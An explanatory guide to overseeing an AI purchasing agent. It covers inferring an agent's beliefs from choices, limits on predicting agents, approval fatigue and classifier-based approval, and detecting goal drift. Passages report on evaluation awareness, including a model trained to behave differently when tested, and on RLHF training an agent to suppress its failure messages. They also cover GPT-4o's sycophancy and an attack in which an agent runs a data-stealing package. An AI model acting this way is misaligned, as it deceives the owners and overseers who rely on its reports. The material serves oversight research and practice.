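The method does not work on an agent that aims only at the next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is best, but not how good it is. If the purchasing agent always picks the supplier most likely to deliver the next part on time, it chooses A whether it expects 95% from A and 80% from B, or 30% and 20%. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer cannot infer any limits on any single probability from such an agent's choices. When all actions are equally likely to succeed, every choice is optimal, whatever that likelihood is.

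### Agents that act partly at random or see only part of the world

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the assumptions, extending the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and agents that see only part of the state. The extended theorem requires a failure rate below one half. An agent with a failure rate of one half could answer every either-or question by tossing a coin, and an observer would learn nothing from its answers.

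The guarantee is also weaker. With N orders in each bet, the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P)L / N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln(2(1 − d) / (1 − 2d)).

For P = 0.5 and d = 0.2, this comes to about 0.21 with 25 orders and 0.09 with 100, compared with 0.11 and 0.06 before. The owner also has to ask each question many times to see which first order the agent places more often.

Cifuentes also shows that it is enough to ask the agent a simpler question, whether it would rather bet on a run of successes or a run of failures. Suppose the purchasing agent prefers betting on seven punctual deliveries in a row from B to betting on one late delivery, but prefers the late delivery to eight punctual ones in a row. If p is the agent's estimate of B's punctuality, then p⁷ ≥ 1 − p ≥ p⁸, so p is between 79.7% and 81.2%. This assumes that the agent always picks the likelier bet and treats deliveries as independent.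 The arithmetic is much easier than for 20 successes in 25, so a language model is less likely to get it wrong.

The extension to agents with a partial view holds even for an agent that can't see anything, because the goals refer to the true state of the world and an agent can reach a goal without noticing. Such an agent can act at random until it reaches the right state, since the theorem has no penalty for delay. Cifuentes warns that the result might be false if speed mattered. Speed usually matters to a buyer of spare parts, so the theorem is weaker support for extracting the purchasing agent's world model than it first appears.

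### Two models that fit every observation

A world model recovered in this way describes present conditions and may not be enough to predict the agent after those conditions change. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can handle every new goal in a fixed environment without knowing which of two things that occur together causes the other. That knowledge matters once someone changes one of them.

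Bellot, Richens and Everitt (*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, 2025) worked out what an observer can still predict. They assume that the observer knows how the agent scores results and that the agent makes the decision its own model predicts will score highest. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the results of each decision in the environment where the observer has watched it.

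In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. The result is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise. It also depends on the patient's blood pressure, which can be at level 0 or 1. Patients come in five equally common types, which nobody can tell apart. The hospital then considers using the AI for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at level 1. The table gives the results for each type, with treatment 0 before the slash and treatment 1 after it.

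| Patient type | Blood pressure before the change | Results before the change | After it, by model 1 | After it, by model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| 2 | Level 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 3 | Level 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| 4 | Level 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| 5 | Level 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Average | | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

Both models fit everything anyone has observed. But once blood pressure is fixed, an AI with model 1 expects 0.2 from treatment 0 and 0.8 from treatment 1, so it chooses treatment 1. An AI with model 2 expects 0.8 and 0.4, so it chooses treatment 0. More records from the same hospital wouldn't help, because the models differ only on types 2, 3 and 5, whom nobody has seen at level 1.

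### Which decisions an observer can rule out

The observer can still put limits on the AI's preference. Types 1 and 4, who make up 40% of patients, were already at level 1, and their results favour treatment 1 by 0.2, averaged over all patients. The other 60% could shift that average by up to 0.6 in either direction, so the AI must expect treatment 1 to be better by between −0.4 and 0.8. This range includes both negative and positive values, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

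The same reasoning gives a general test. Suppose a change fixes some condition at the value z, results are either good or bad, and the observer has no further information about the case. The observer can rule out decision e if some other decision d satisfies

P(good result and z | d) − P(good result and z | e) > 1 − P(z | e).

To pass the test, the advantage of d already seen under z must be greater than the share of cases in which e was never seen under z. If no alternative passes, some model fits the observations and makes e the best choice.

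Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if only one decision remains. Weak predictability can be enough for safety if the decision it rules out is the dangerous one.

Suppose the purchasing agent must choose one supplier for all the workshop's seals, and its score is the share that arrive on time. The workshop currently sends 80% of its requests before noon, and for those, supplier A is on time 90% of the time and supplier B 60%. The owner now decides that all requests must go out before noon. A's advantage is 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24, which is greater than the unseen share of 0.2, so the agent will not choose B. The agent is strongly predictable if A and B are the only suppliers, but only weakly predictable if there is also a supplier C that the owner can't rule out as the agent's choice.

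If just 70% of requests had gone out before noon, with the same punctuality, A's advantage would be 0.21. That is less than the unseen share of 0.3, so the owner could no longer rule out B. The afternoon requests might be for unusual seals that A delivers late at any hour, and the agent might know this.

Watching the agent in more environments narrows the range of decisions it might make in a new one. If the firm plans to change both its courier and its ordering hours, a trial with only the new courier can help. But if the agent learns that something has changed and nobody can say how, the observer can't rule out any decision, however much past behaviour they have recorded.

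The limits also widen if the assumptions hold only approximately. Bellot and colleagues calculated this for the medical AI:

| What the observer can assume | Least advantage of treatment 1 over 0 | Least advantage of treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's expectations are exact and its goal is known | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Its expectations may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It counts at least 90% of the good results as good | −0.64 | −0.82 |
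| Nothing about how its goal relates to the recorded results | −1 | −1 |

The last row means an observer who knows nothing about the agent's goal can't rule anything out. The owner of the purchasing agent should therefore run the test orders for "cheapest", "fastest" and "favour A" before predicting what the agent will do in new conditions.

Some of an agent's expectations remain hidden whatever it does. Under one definition of fairness, a person should have had the same result if they had belonged to another group. Bellot and colleagues prove that an AI's behaviour is always compatible both with its expecting no difference between the two results and with its expecting a large one.

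These limits are deliberately cautious and allow for every model that fits the data, including contrived ones such as model 2, where fixing blood pressure reverses the effect of treatment for some patients. An observer who knows something about the mechanism can exclude many of these models and predict more. For example, the owner may know that the time of a request affects only whether it catches the day's van. This knowledge comes from understanding the business, and the agent's log cannot replace it, however long it is.

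### Agents that react to being tested

Another possible problem is evaluation awareness, where an agent behaves differently because of signs that someone is testing it. The agent need not recognise that it is being tested. For example, a purchasing agent that treats round prices differently is evaluation-aware if all the test cases the owner wrote use round prices and real quotes don't.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026, preprint) gives two reasons an agent may behave differently outside its tests. The agent may be fragile and depend on some feature of the tests by accident, or it may use that feature to pursue one objective in tests and another elsewhere. An owner can't tell which is true from test results alone.

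The preprint gives a simple example of an agent crossing a grid with deadly lava. All 1,000 test layouts have blue guardrails around the bridge, but only half of the layouts in real use do. One imagined agent avoids lava everywhere. Another relies on the guardrails to find its way and fails without them. A third takes the safe route when it sees many guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. Because every test layout has guardrails, the owner can't tell from the tests which agent is which.

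Santos-Grueiro states the general point as a theorem with three assumptions:

1. The evaluator sees the agent's behaviour in only a finite set of interactions.
2. The possible agents include some that react to signs of a test.
3. Two of the possible agents behave identically in all the tested interactions but differently in others.

Therefore, no test of this kind can show which of the two agents the evaluator has. The record depends only on behaviour in the tested interactions, so any given record is equally likely with either agent. Repeating the tests doesn't change this. In statistical terms, the agent's true objective is not identifiable from these tests.

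The conclusion follows almost immediately from the third assumption. An untested interaction could always go differently, and this is as true of bridges and medicines as it is of agents. Evaluation awareness makes the problem worse because testers usually rely on tested cases being typical of the rest, and they may not be if the agent reacts to signs of a test. The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is for any particular agent.

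To show that such agents can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when the prompt clearly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when the prompt conveyed the same intent only indirectly. Ordinary training on examples was enough. Because the behaviour was deliberately trained, the demonstration doesn't measure how often the largest commercial models react to tests without such training.

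Santos-Grueiro also stresses that behavioural tests remain informative. They can find failures, measure how well an agent copes with known difficulties, and establish bounds on its behaviour under the tested conditions, but they don't certify that it has the right objective in every situation.

The preprint also gives the owner a way to reduce the problem. Let I be the mutual information, measured in natural units rather than bits, between what the agent observes and whether it is in a test. If tests and real use are equally common, the chance of any given action can differ between them by at most

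√(2 × I).

Suppose round prices appear in 60% of the purchasing agent's tests and 40% of its real orders, and nothing else distinguishes the two. Then I is about 0.02, and the chance of any action can differ by at most about 20 percentage points between tests and real orders. If the agent overpays A in 10% of tests, it does so in no more than about 30% of comparable real orders. If round prices appeared in every test and in no real order, the formula would give a number above 1, so it wouldn't limit the difference.

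The owner rarely knows *I*, but can estimate it roughly by asking a colleague to separate a shuffled mix of test cases and real orders. If the colleague does much better than chance, the tests need to look more realistic. If the colleague does poorly, that is weaker evidence that the tests are realistic enough, because a language model may notice patterns that a person misses.

### Planning tests and reading the results

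Before testing, the owner should write down exactly which change the agent will face. Suppose supplier C will close for August, and the owner wants to know how often the agent will then pay supplier A more than supplier B charges for the same part and delivery date. The owner can take 60 past orders, remove C's quotes and leave everything else unchanged, including the message layout and the agent's memory. These cases are closer to what will happen in August than invented ones with tidy numbers.

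Testing the agent during its ordinary work is better still. The owner could disconnect C's quoting service for a few days and lower the approval limit to zero, so that the owner can cancel any bad order before it goes through. The test stays hidden only if the scaffold doesn't show the agent the new limit.

The owner should also record which conditions the tests covered, since the results apply only to those.

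| Condition | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | A and B both in stock | A or B out of stock |
| Order size | Up to $1,500 | $1,500 to $2,000 |
| Parts | Seals and bearings | Motors |
| Memory | As it was on the day of the test | Notes the agent makes later |
| Model | The version in use in July | Any later version |

Suppose the agent doesn't overpay in any of the 60 written cases. If they are a fair sample of the covered conditions, the owner can be 95% confident that it would overpay in fewer than about 3/60 = 5% of such cases. If signs of testing are as strong as in the example of round prices, the rate in real orders could be up to 20 points higher, or 25%. And if 10% of August's orders fall outside the covered conditions, the agent might overpay on all of those. The upper limit for August is then

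0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 100% = 32.5%.

The true rate may well be close to zero, but the tests don't establish that. The calculation mainly helps the owner decide what to do next. Doubling the number of written cases to 120 would lower the limit only to about 30%. Running the original 60 as hidden tests among real orders would lower it to 14.5%, if the agent has no way to notice them. Most of that 14.5% would come from the untested conditions, so the owner should test motors and larger orders next.

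## Giving feedback, and what it does to the agent's autonomy

An owner can respond to an agent's actions in three ways. The owner can approve, refuse or interrupt an action, which changes what the agent may do but not the agent itself. The owner can also correct the agent or add a note to its memory, which changes what it does next for as long as the model receives that text. Finally, the owner can rate the agent's actions. A developer may train the model on those ratings, and training changes the agent's policy everywhere, including in situations the owner never rated.

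At the invented firm, the owner could cancel a $2,400 order of seals from B, tell the agent to get quotes from all three suppliers before it buys, or press the thumbs-down button under its message. Cancelling affects only that order, while the instruction affects every later order until someone removes it. The thumbs-down has no effect that the firm can see, and the owner would have to check the vendor's terms to learn who receives it and whether anybody trains on it.

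### How people use approvals and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on two sources. One is Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming agent, whose sessions the company can follow from start to finish. The other is a sample of 998,481 tool calls from agents that customers built on Anthropic's models. The company can see these calls only one at a time.

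New users of Claude Code, with fewer than 50 sessions, have it approve every action automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, users do this in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.) Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers check each action beforehand, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

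That is plausible, but other things could produce the same figures. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some of the rise in automatic approval may only reflect people eventually changing the setting. Experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more input. People who disliked the agent probably stopped using it long before their 750th session. Not every interruption corrects a mistake, either. People supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% they already had enough help to carry on alone. The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% therefore doesn't establish that experienced users catch more bad actions.

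The agent can also stop on its own to ask a person for a decision. On more complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. Anthropic cautions that it may not have stopped at the right moments.

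The company could see much less of what its customers' agents did. It couldn't reliably tell which requests came from the same agent, so it couldn't reconstruct a sequence of actions. It also couldn't tell whether a financial trade was real or simulated, or whether someone at the customer's firm checked the work afterwards. Claude classified the calls, and manual checks found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the finding that 73% of calls had a human in the loop is an upper bound. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex.

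Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where people can run the result and see if it works. Habits may differ in purchasing, where a poor choice of supplier can take weeks to show.

### Approval fatigue

An approval step protects the owner only if somebody reads the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the whole plans the agent presents. A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness. To find out whether users are paying attention or approving out of habit, someone has to slip in requests that should be refused.

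Anthropic had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and swap one permission request in each session for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. None of their own files were at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also making the case for a product that replaces manual approval.

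An independent study also found weak review, though the result was less extreme. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the person had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, a model reviewed the actions and referred only the doubtful ones to the person. A third group set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

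| Group | Requests per person | Excess actions approved when asked | Excess actions blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every action | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| Model reviews first | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| Sets standing rules | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

Participants made standing rules calmly and in advance, which should have helped, but they set 81% of them to "ask", postponing the decision, and then mostly said yes. The 67% may be skewed because anyone who had chosen "never" didn't see those requests, and the people who did see them may have been more permissive to start with. The last column avoids this problem because it counts automatic blocks. Yan assigned the first participants at random but later recruited more people for the standing-rules group only, and no real money was at stake.

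Requests may also leave out information the reviewer needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and counts user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval of everything. In 31, the request was uninformative, for example because it named a script without explaining what the script would do. A request that reads "Order 4471, supplier B, $2,400" is also uninformative, because the purchasing agent's owner would need to see the quotes from suppliers A and C beside it.

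Repeated approval is therefore poor evidence of what an owner wants. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that scrutiny varied with trust, the importance of the task and time pressure, and they advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences. If the purchasing agent's scaffold offered to approve all orders from B automatically because the owner approved the last 30, the owner should first ask how many of those 30 anyone read.

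### Leaving approval to a second model

In the August change, Anthropic made automated approval the default for Claude Code on its individual and team plans. A classifier model labels each tool call as safe or risky before it runs. Safe calls go ahead, and the agent has to find another way around a blocked one. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the person for approval.

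The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only six that the classifier would have let through, so adding human review would have raised the total to 943, a gain of just over half a percentage point.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated approval. Nobody assigned users to a mode, so the two groups may have differed in their tasks or in how careful they were. In a separate exercise, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, planted synthetic attacks in coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

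The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) accepts that automated approval is better than asking people to confirm every few steps. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run, and he wants more independent confirmation. He also describes an attack he doubts any classifier could stop, in which the agent follows a project's instructions to run an ordinary-looking package that steals data. He responds by keeping agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

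A check of this kind looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. Paying B 4% more than A quoted is none of these. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced the feature, also warns that the classifier can err when it lacks context about the user's environment. The invented firm would do better with its own rule that puts on hold any order costing more than the cheapest quote in the log.

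The response to an alarm also matters. The reviewing model in Yan's study flagged all seven excess actions, but the people it referred them to approved nearly half.

### What less review costs

Suppose that 1% of the purchasing agent's 200 monthly orders are bad and that bad orders occur independently. If the owner reads n orders and notices a bad one with probability c, the chance of catching at least one in a month is

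1 − (1 − 0.01c)ⁿ.

| How the owner reviews | Orders read | Chance of noticing a bad order | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every order, attentively | 200 | 100% | 0.87 |
| Every order, as inattentively as the paid testers | 200 | 13.6% | 0.24 |
| A random 10%, attentively | 20 | 100% | 0.18 |
| The 20 riskiest orders, if 5% of those are bad | 20 | 100% | 0.64 |

Moving from full review to a random 10% cuts the chance from 0.87 to 0.18 if the owner was reading properly before. The owner then takes five months on average to come across the first bad order, by which time the agent will have placed about ten. If the owner was clicking through the requests, the change lowers the chance only a little, because reading 27 orders attentively is about as effective as reading 200 at the testers' rate.

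Review also takes the owner's time. If reading an order takes three minutes and stopping a bad one saves $150, reviewing every order takes ten hours a month and saves $300, which is worthwhile only if the owner's time costs less than $30 an hour. Reviewing only the 20 riskiest orders takes one hour and saves $150.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, builds fatigue into a model of this kind. A reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first C requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each additional request, down to a minimum of 20%. In simulations with 125 difficult actions and C = 25, sending the reviewer everything let 57% of the dangerous actions through, while sending only the riskiest 64% let 42% through. The shape of the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which Turan didn't fit to real people.

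Under the same curve, an owner who read all 200 orders in one sitting would notice about 38% of the bad ones. Reading a random 25 would catch fewer, because most bad orders would go unread. Reading the 25 riskiest would catch more if they included half of the bad orders. Reading all 200 in eight sittings of 25 would catch every bad order if a rest between sittings fully restored the owner's attention.

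The owner should still review a few orders chosen at random. Reviewing only the risky ones can't show how often the rest are bad, and it misses any kind of bad order that nobody thought to call risky.

Someone also has to check the reviewer. A colleague could plant ten bad requests over a month and count how many the reviewer refuses. If the reviewer refused four, the true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, so a test this small can identify only a very poor or a very good reviewer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking how acceptance rates shift as people tire, and whether the agent's messages become more confident or easier to skim at the same time. It also recommends that whoever reviews an action should not benefit from its approval, so at the firm, a mechanic who is waiting for a part should not review the request for it.

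### Corrections and what the agent remembers

Refusing an order stops it but doesn't give the agent a reason. Salerno and colleagues recommend that software let people distinguish refusing a single action from ruling out a whole approach. If the owner refuses an order from C because C has the firm's old delivery address, the agent may write "avoid C" in its memory and still be skipping C a year later. To the owner, this would look like a bias towards A and B.

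A useful correction therefore includes the reason, the orders it applies to and the date it expires: "Don't order from C until it has our new address; ask me again on 1 June." Some products also let a person edit a pending action before it runs. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand back control for this purpose, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The owner could change the supplier from B to A and let the order through, but would still need to tell the agent whether this was a one-time exception.

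Corrections that work also make the agent's goal harder to infer from its behaviour. Suppose the owner tells the purchasing agent to get three quotes for every order. An agent that wants the lowest price will comply, but so will one that favours supplier B, because it can collect the quotes and still buy from B. The owner can now learn from the requests for quotes only that the agent follows the instruction. To find out whether the correction changed more than intended, the owner should run the test orders before and after it, including some that the correction doesn't mention.

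### Scoring autonomy from behaviour

All of this changes how far the agent acts without its owner, so it is useful to have a figure that tracks it. The five levels of autonomy are too coarse for that. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, propose a score based on logged tasks. The initiative rate, IR, is the share of tasks that the agent set itself. The consultation rate, CR, is the share on which it consulted someone. The score is

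AS = w₁ × IR + w₂ × (1 − CR),

with weights that add up to one.

Suppose the purchasing agent handles 200 tasks in a month, starts 60 of them itself and consults the owner on 20. With equal weights, its score is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.60. The next month the agent consults the owner on only four, and the score rises to 0.64. The score would also have risen to 0.64 if the agent had still consulted the owner on 20 tasks but started 76 itself. These changes call for different responses, so the owner should record the two rates separately. A consultation that the owner approved in one second also counts the same as one that took ten minutes.

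Trumpler and colleagues tested the score in 240 runs of the beer game, a simulated supply chain in which a factory, a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer each order stock from the next firm up. They changed the agents' instructions to vary how autonomous they were. Higher scores went with lower costs for the distributor and higher costs for the retailer, with no clear effect for the other two, so the experiment can show that autonomy is separate from performance. The simulated person approved every request and never offered advice, so the experiment can't show what an agent loses when it stops consulting someone who knows the business.

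In Anthropic's study, Claude rated each tool call from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk, using general judgement rather than fixed criteria. Automated cryptocurrency trading averaged 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 and 4.4. Anthropic uses these scores to compare actions with one another and attaches little meaning to any single number.

### Training on ratings of what people can see

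In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's behaviour, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. The raters often see only part of what happened. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Lang, Foote and colleagues worked out what training favours in that case.

Let J be the true average value of a policy and J_obs the average value that people would give it from what they see. E⁺ is the average amount by which they overrate its results, and E⁻ the average amount by which they underrate them. It follows that

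J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

Training on the ratings maximises J_obs. Suppose the trained policy looks better than the best policy but is actually worse. Its J_obs is then higher and its J lower, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher too. Either people overrate the trained policy more (a higher E⁺), which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or they underrate it less (a lower E⁻) because of something that makes the real result worse, which they call overjustification. Both can happen together. The proof doesn't require the agent to intend to deceive anyone, but it does assume that the same events always look the same to the rater.

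Suppose the purchasing agent can try a rush order, which succeeds half the time. Success is worth $60 to the firm and failure costs $40. If the agent suppresses the failure message, the failure costs $50 instead, because the workshop finds out late. When the owner sees no message, they think there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the agent never tried.

| What the agent does | True average value | Average value as the owner sees it |
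|---|---|---|
| Tries, and reports failures | $10 | $10 |
| Tries, and suppresses failure messages | $5 | $25 |
| Doesn't try | $0 | −$10 |

Ratings based on the last column train the agent to suppress its failure messages. Reporting failures would look better only if the owner read silence as a hidden failure more than 80% of the time. An owner who knew exactly how the agent behaved would not misread silence, because an agent that always tries and always hides its failures is silent only when it has failed.

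Too much suspicion leads to overjustification. If the owner assumes that an agent which reports nothing has done nothing, they will give higher ratings to one that sends staff a page about every routine delivery. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends an hour-long meeting going through last week's work to impress a supervisor, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

Training that accounts for the rater's limited view works better, but not always well enough. In four small simulations, ordinary training never found the best policy. A version that included information about what the simulated rater could see, and what the rater believed about the rest, found it in three, once by luck. In the fourth, two outcomes looked identical to the rater, so no number of ratings could distinguish their values. These simulations used simple artificial tasks rather than language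 models. Lang and colleagues cite two other studies from 2024, by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, as evidence that similar behaviour emerges in practice.

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this reward weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

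OpenAI's tests before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and it based its decision on the users' response. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

The case only partly matches the theory. Users could see every word of an answer but not its effect on their lives a month later, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company focused too much on short-term feedback. But the update included several changes at once, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

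Yan's experiment adds newer evidence that users' ratings can fail to reflect important differences between designs. People in all three groups reported a lot of control, and no rating differed reliably between the groups, although the group with standing rules had let through about one and a half more excess actions per person than the group that approved everything. Asking users how much control they felt would therefore have given an owner no reason to avoid the least protective of the three designs.

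### Whether to watch actions or results

Economists have long studied what an employer should observe about someone whose effort is hidden. Bengt Holmström showed in *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) that an extra signal is worth using, however noisy, if it adds information about the action to what the employer already observes. In symbols, a signal y is worthless alongside a result x only if

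f(x, y | a) = g(x | a) × h(y | x),

which means that, once x is known, y no longer depends on the action a.

A signal can be useful even if the agent can't influence it. Suppose a delivery is late 5% of the time after a careful choice of supplier and 25% of the time after a careless one, but during a lorry strike 90% of deliveries are late either way. Strikes affect one order in five. A late delivery is then 0.38/0.22 ≈ 1.7 times as likely after a careless choice as after a careful one. If the owner checks the news, the ratio rises to 5 if there was no strike and falls to 1 if there was, in which case the owner learns nothing about the agent from the delay. By contrast, a message that says "I compared all suppliers carefully" after every order has no value as a signal by Holmström's test.

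More information can still do harm. Andrea Prat's *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005) distinguishes between observing an expert's actions and observing their consequences, when the expert wants to appear able. If the employer sees the actions, the expert may ignore useful private information and do what people expect an able expert to do. The decisions then get worse, and the employer has more trouble telling which experts are able.

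Suppose that A is the right supplier for 80% of orders, and that the purchasing agent's reading of the quotes points to the right supplier 90% of the time. When its reading favours B, B is in fact right with probability

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%,

so the agent should buy from B. But an owner who rates the choice on sight, knowing only that A is usually right, will mark it down. Training on such ratings favours an agent that always picks A and is right 80% of the time instead of 90%. The orders would also no longer reveal whether the agent can read a quote. Ratings given after delivery would favour the better agent.

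Neither result transfers to AI agents without changes. Holmström's employee values money and dislikes effort and risk, whereas a rented model with fixed weights isn't paid. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies the economists' categories to language models, including hidden actions and hidden types (an agent that conceals what it is like before anyone deploys it), but also raises the question of what it would mean for a model to enter a contract. The statistical part of Holmström's argument still applies, because whether a strike report helps the owner interpret a late delivery doesn't depend on wages.

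A developer who trains the agent can use reward as an incentive, much as an employer uses pay. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), an algorithm learned what share of the proceeds to offer an agent already trained to respond as profitably as possible. It tried 21 shares over 3,000 rounds and settled close to the one that theory predicts. But the agent had been trained to behave as the theory assumes, and models without that training may follow the theory less closely. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Phelps and Ranson in which a model's earlier training could override what its user wanted in an online shopping task. Promising the purchasing agent a bonus for finding cheap seals may therefore have no effect.

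Prat's expert conforms because he cares about his reputation. A language model need not have that concern, but training on ratings of its actions could produce the same conformity, as in the example of A and B. The experiment on contracts is about payment for results and doesn't test this.

An AI agent's owner also has an advantage over Prat's employer. The employer may have to promise not to look at the expert's action, because an expert who expects to be judged on it will conform. The agent's owner can record every action, block the dangerous ones and still send only verified results to whoever does the training. This fails if the agent behaves differently whenever it detects monitoring. It also requires results that the agent can't make look better than they are, so the delivery date should come from the person who signs for the crate, not from the agent's own report.

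## Noticing that the agent's goals have changed

Suppose a firm's purchasing agent has sent about 10% of its orders to the most expensive of three suppliers for a year, usually because the others were slow or out of stock. Then the share rises to 25%. A changed goal could explain the rise, but so could several more ordinary causes, and each calls for a different response. For example, if one of the cheaper suppliers has run out of seals, rewriting the agent's instructions won't help.

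### Rival explanations and how to separate them

| Explanation | How it might arise at the firm | Check |
|---|---|---|
| New or lost instructions | A mechanic has written "I need everything tomorrow" | Run recent orders with the old instructions; the old behaviour returns |
| New prices or circumstances | B and C are short of stock | Run old quotes with today's agent; it chooses as it used to |
| A new option | The vendor has connected a tool for express delivery | Run recent orders without the tool; the old behaviour returns |
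| A silent change of model | The vendor has moved to another version | Restore everything the owner controls; the choices still differ |
| A failure of ability | The agent misreads quotes that list tax separately | Ask it to rank the quotes by price; it gets them wrong |
| A changed goal | The agent now pays extra to buy from A | It ranks the quotes correctly, and test orders show a consistent new preference |

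These explanations can overlap. For instance, a new model may have a different goal. The owner can then test for model substitution to help find the source of the change, and use test orders to see what the agent now prefers.

Most of these checks are replays. While the agent is behaving well, the owner saves a set of cases, each with its quotes, instructions, tools and, if the vendor allows it, a copy of the agent's memory. When behaviour changes, the owner turns off the agent's ability to place orders and runs the cases again as saved. If the agent chooses as it did before, the cause is something the replay restored. The owner then brings back the current instructions, quotes, tools and memory one at a time until the new behaviour appears. Two changes may be needed to produce it, such as a new tool and a note about when to use it. If the agent still chooses differently with everything restored,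 the cause is probably in the model or the scaffold.

The owner has to decide which parts of a replay to take from the record and which to run live. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) tested this on six recorded agent failures, using simulated models. They altered the code of the agents' tools so that an unsafe action could get through. Replays that ran the altered code live caught every such change, but replays that took everything from the record caught none. To test the purchasing agent's choices, the owner needs recorded quotes and a live model. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes doing this in batches of about 50 past cases and counting how often the agent reaches the same conclusion. Each saved case should include quotes from all three suppliers, because the agent may request a quote during the replay that it didn't request the first time.

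*RADE* (2026) summarises a replay as the share of cases whose outcome changed:

D = P[g_before(x) ≠ g_after(x)],

where g(x) is the outcome of case x. The owner has to record outcomes in enough detail. If g records only whether the agent ordered, asked or refused, a switch from B to A leaves D at zero.

D can also be above zero when nothing has changed, because a model can answer the same question differently when asked again. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a comparison of two OpenAI models from 2023 in which one gave inconsistent answers to 2.8% of repeated questions and the other to 7.0%. Kaplan therefore starts with a null test, which compares two samples from the same version to measure the difference that chance alone produces.

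Comparing the agent's choices on the same cases before and after is more sensitive than comparing two averages. Suppose the purchasing agent's choice changes in 10 of 60 saved cases, nine times towards the most expensive supplier and once away from it. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

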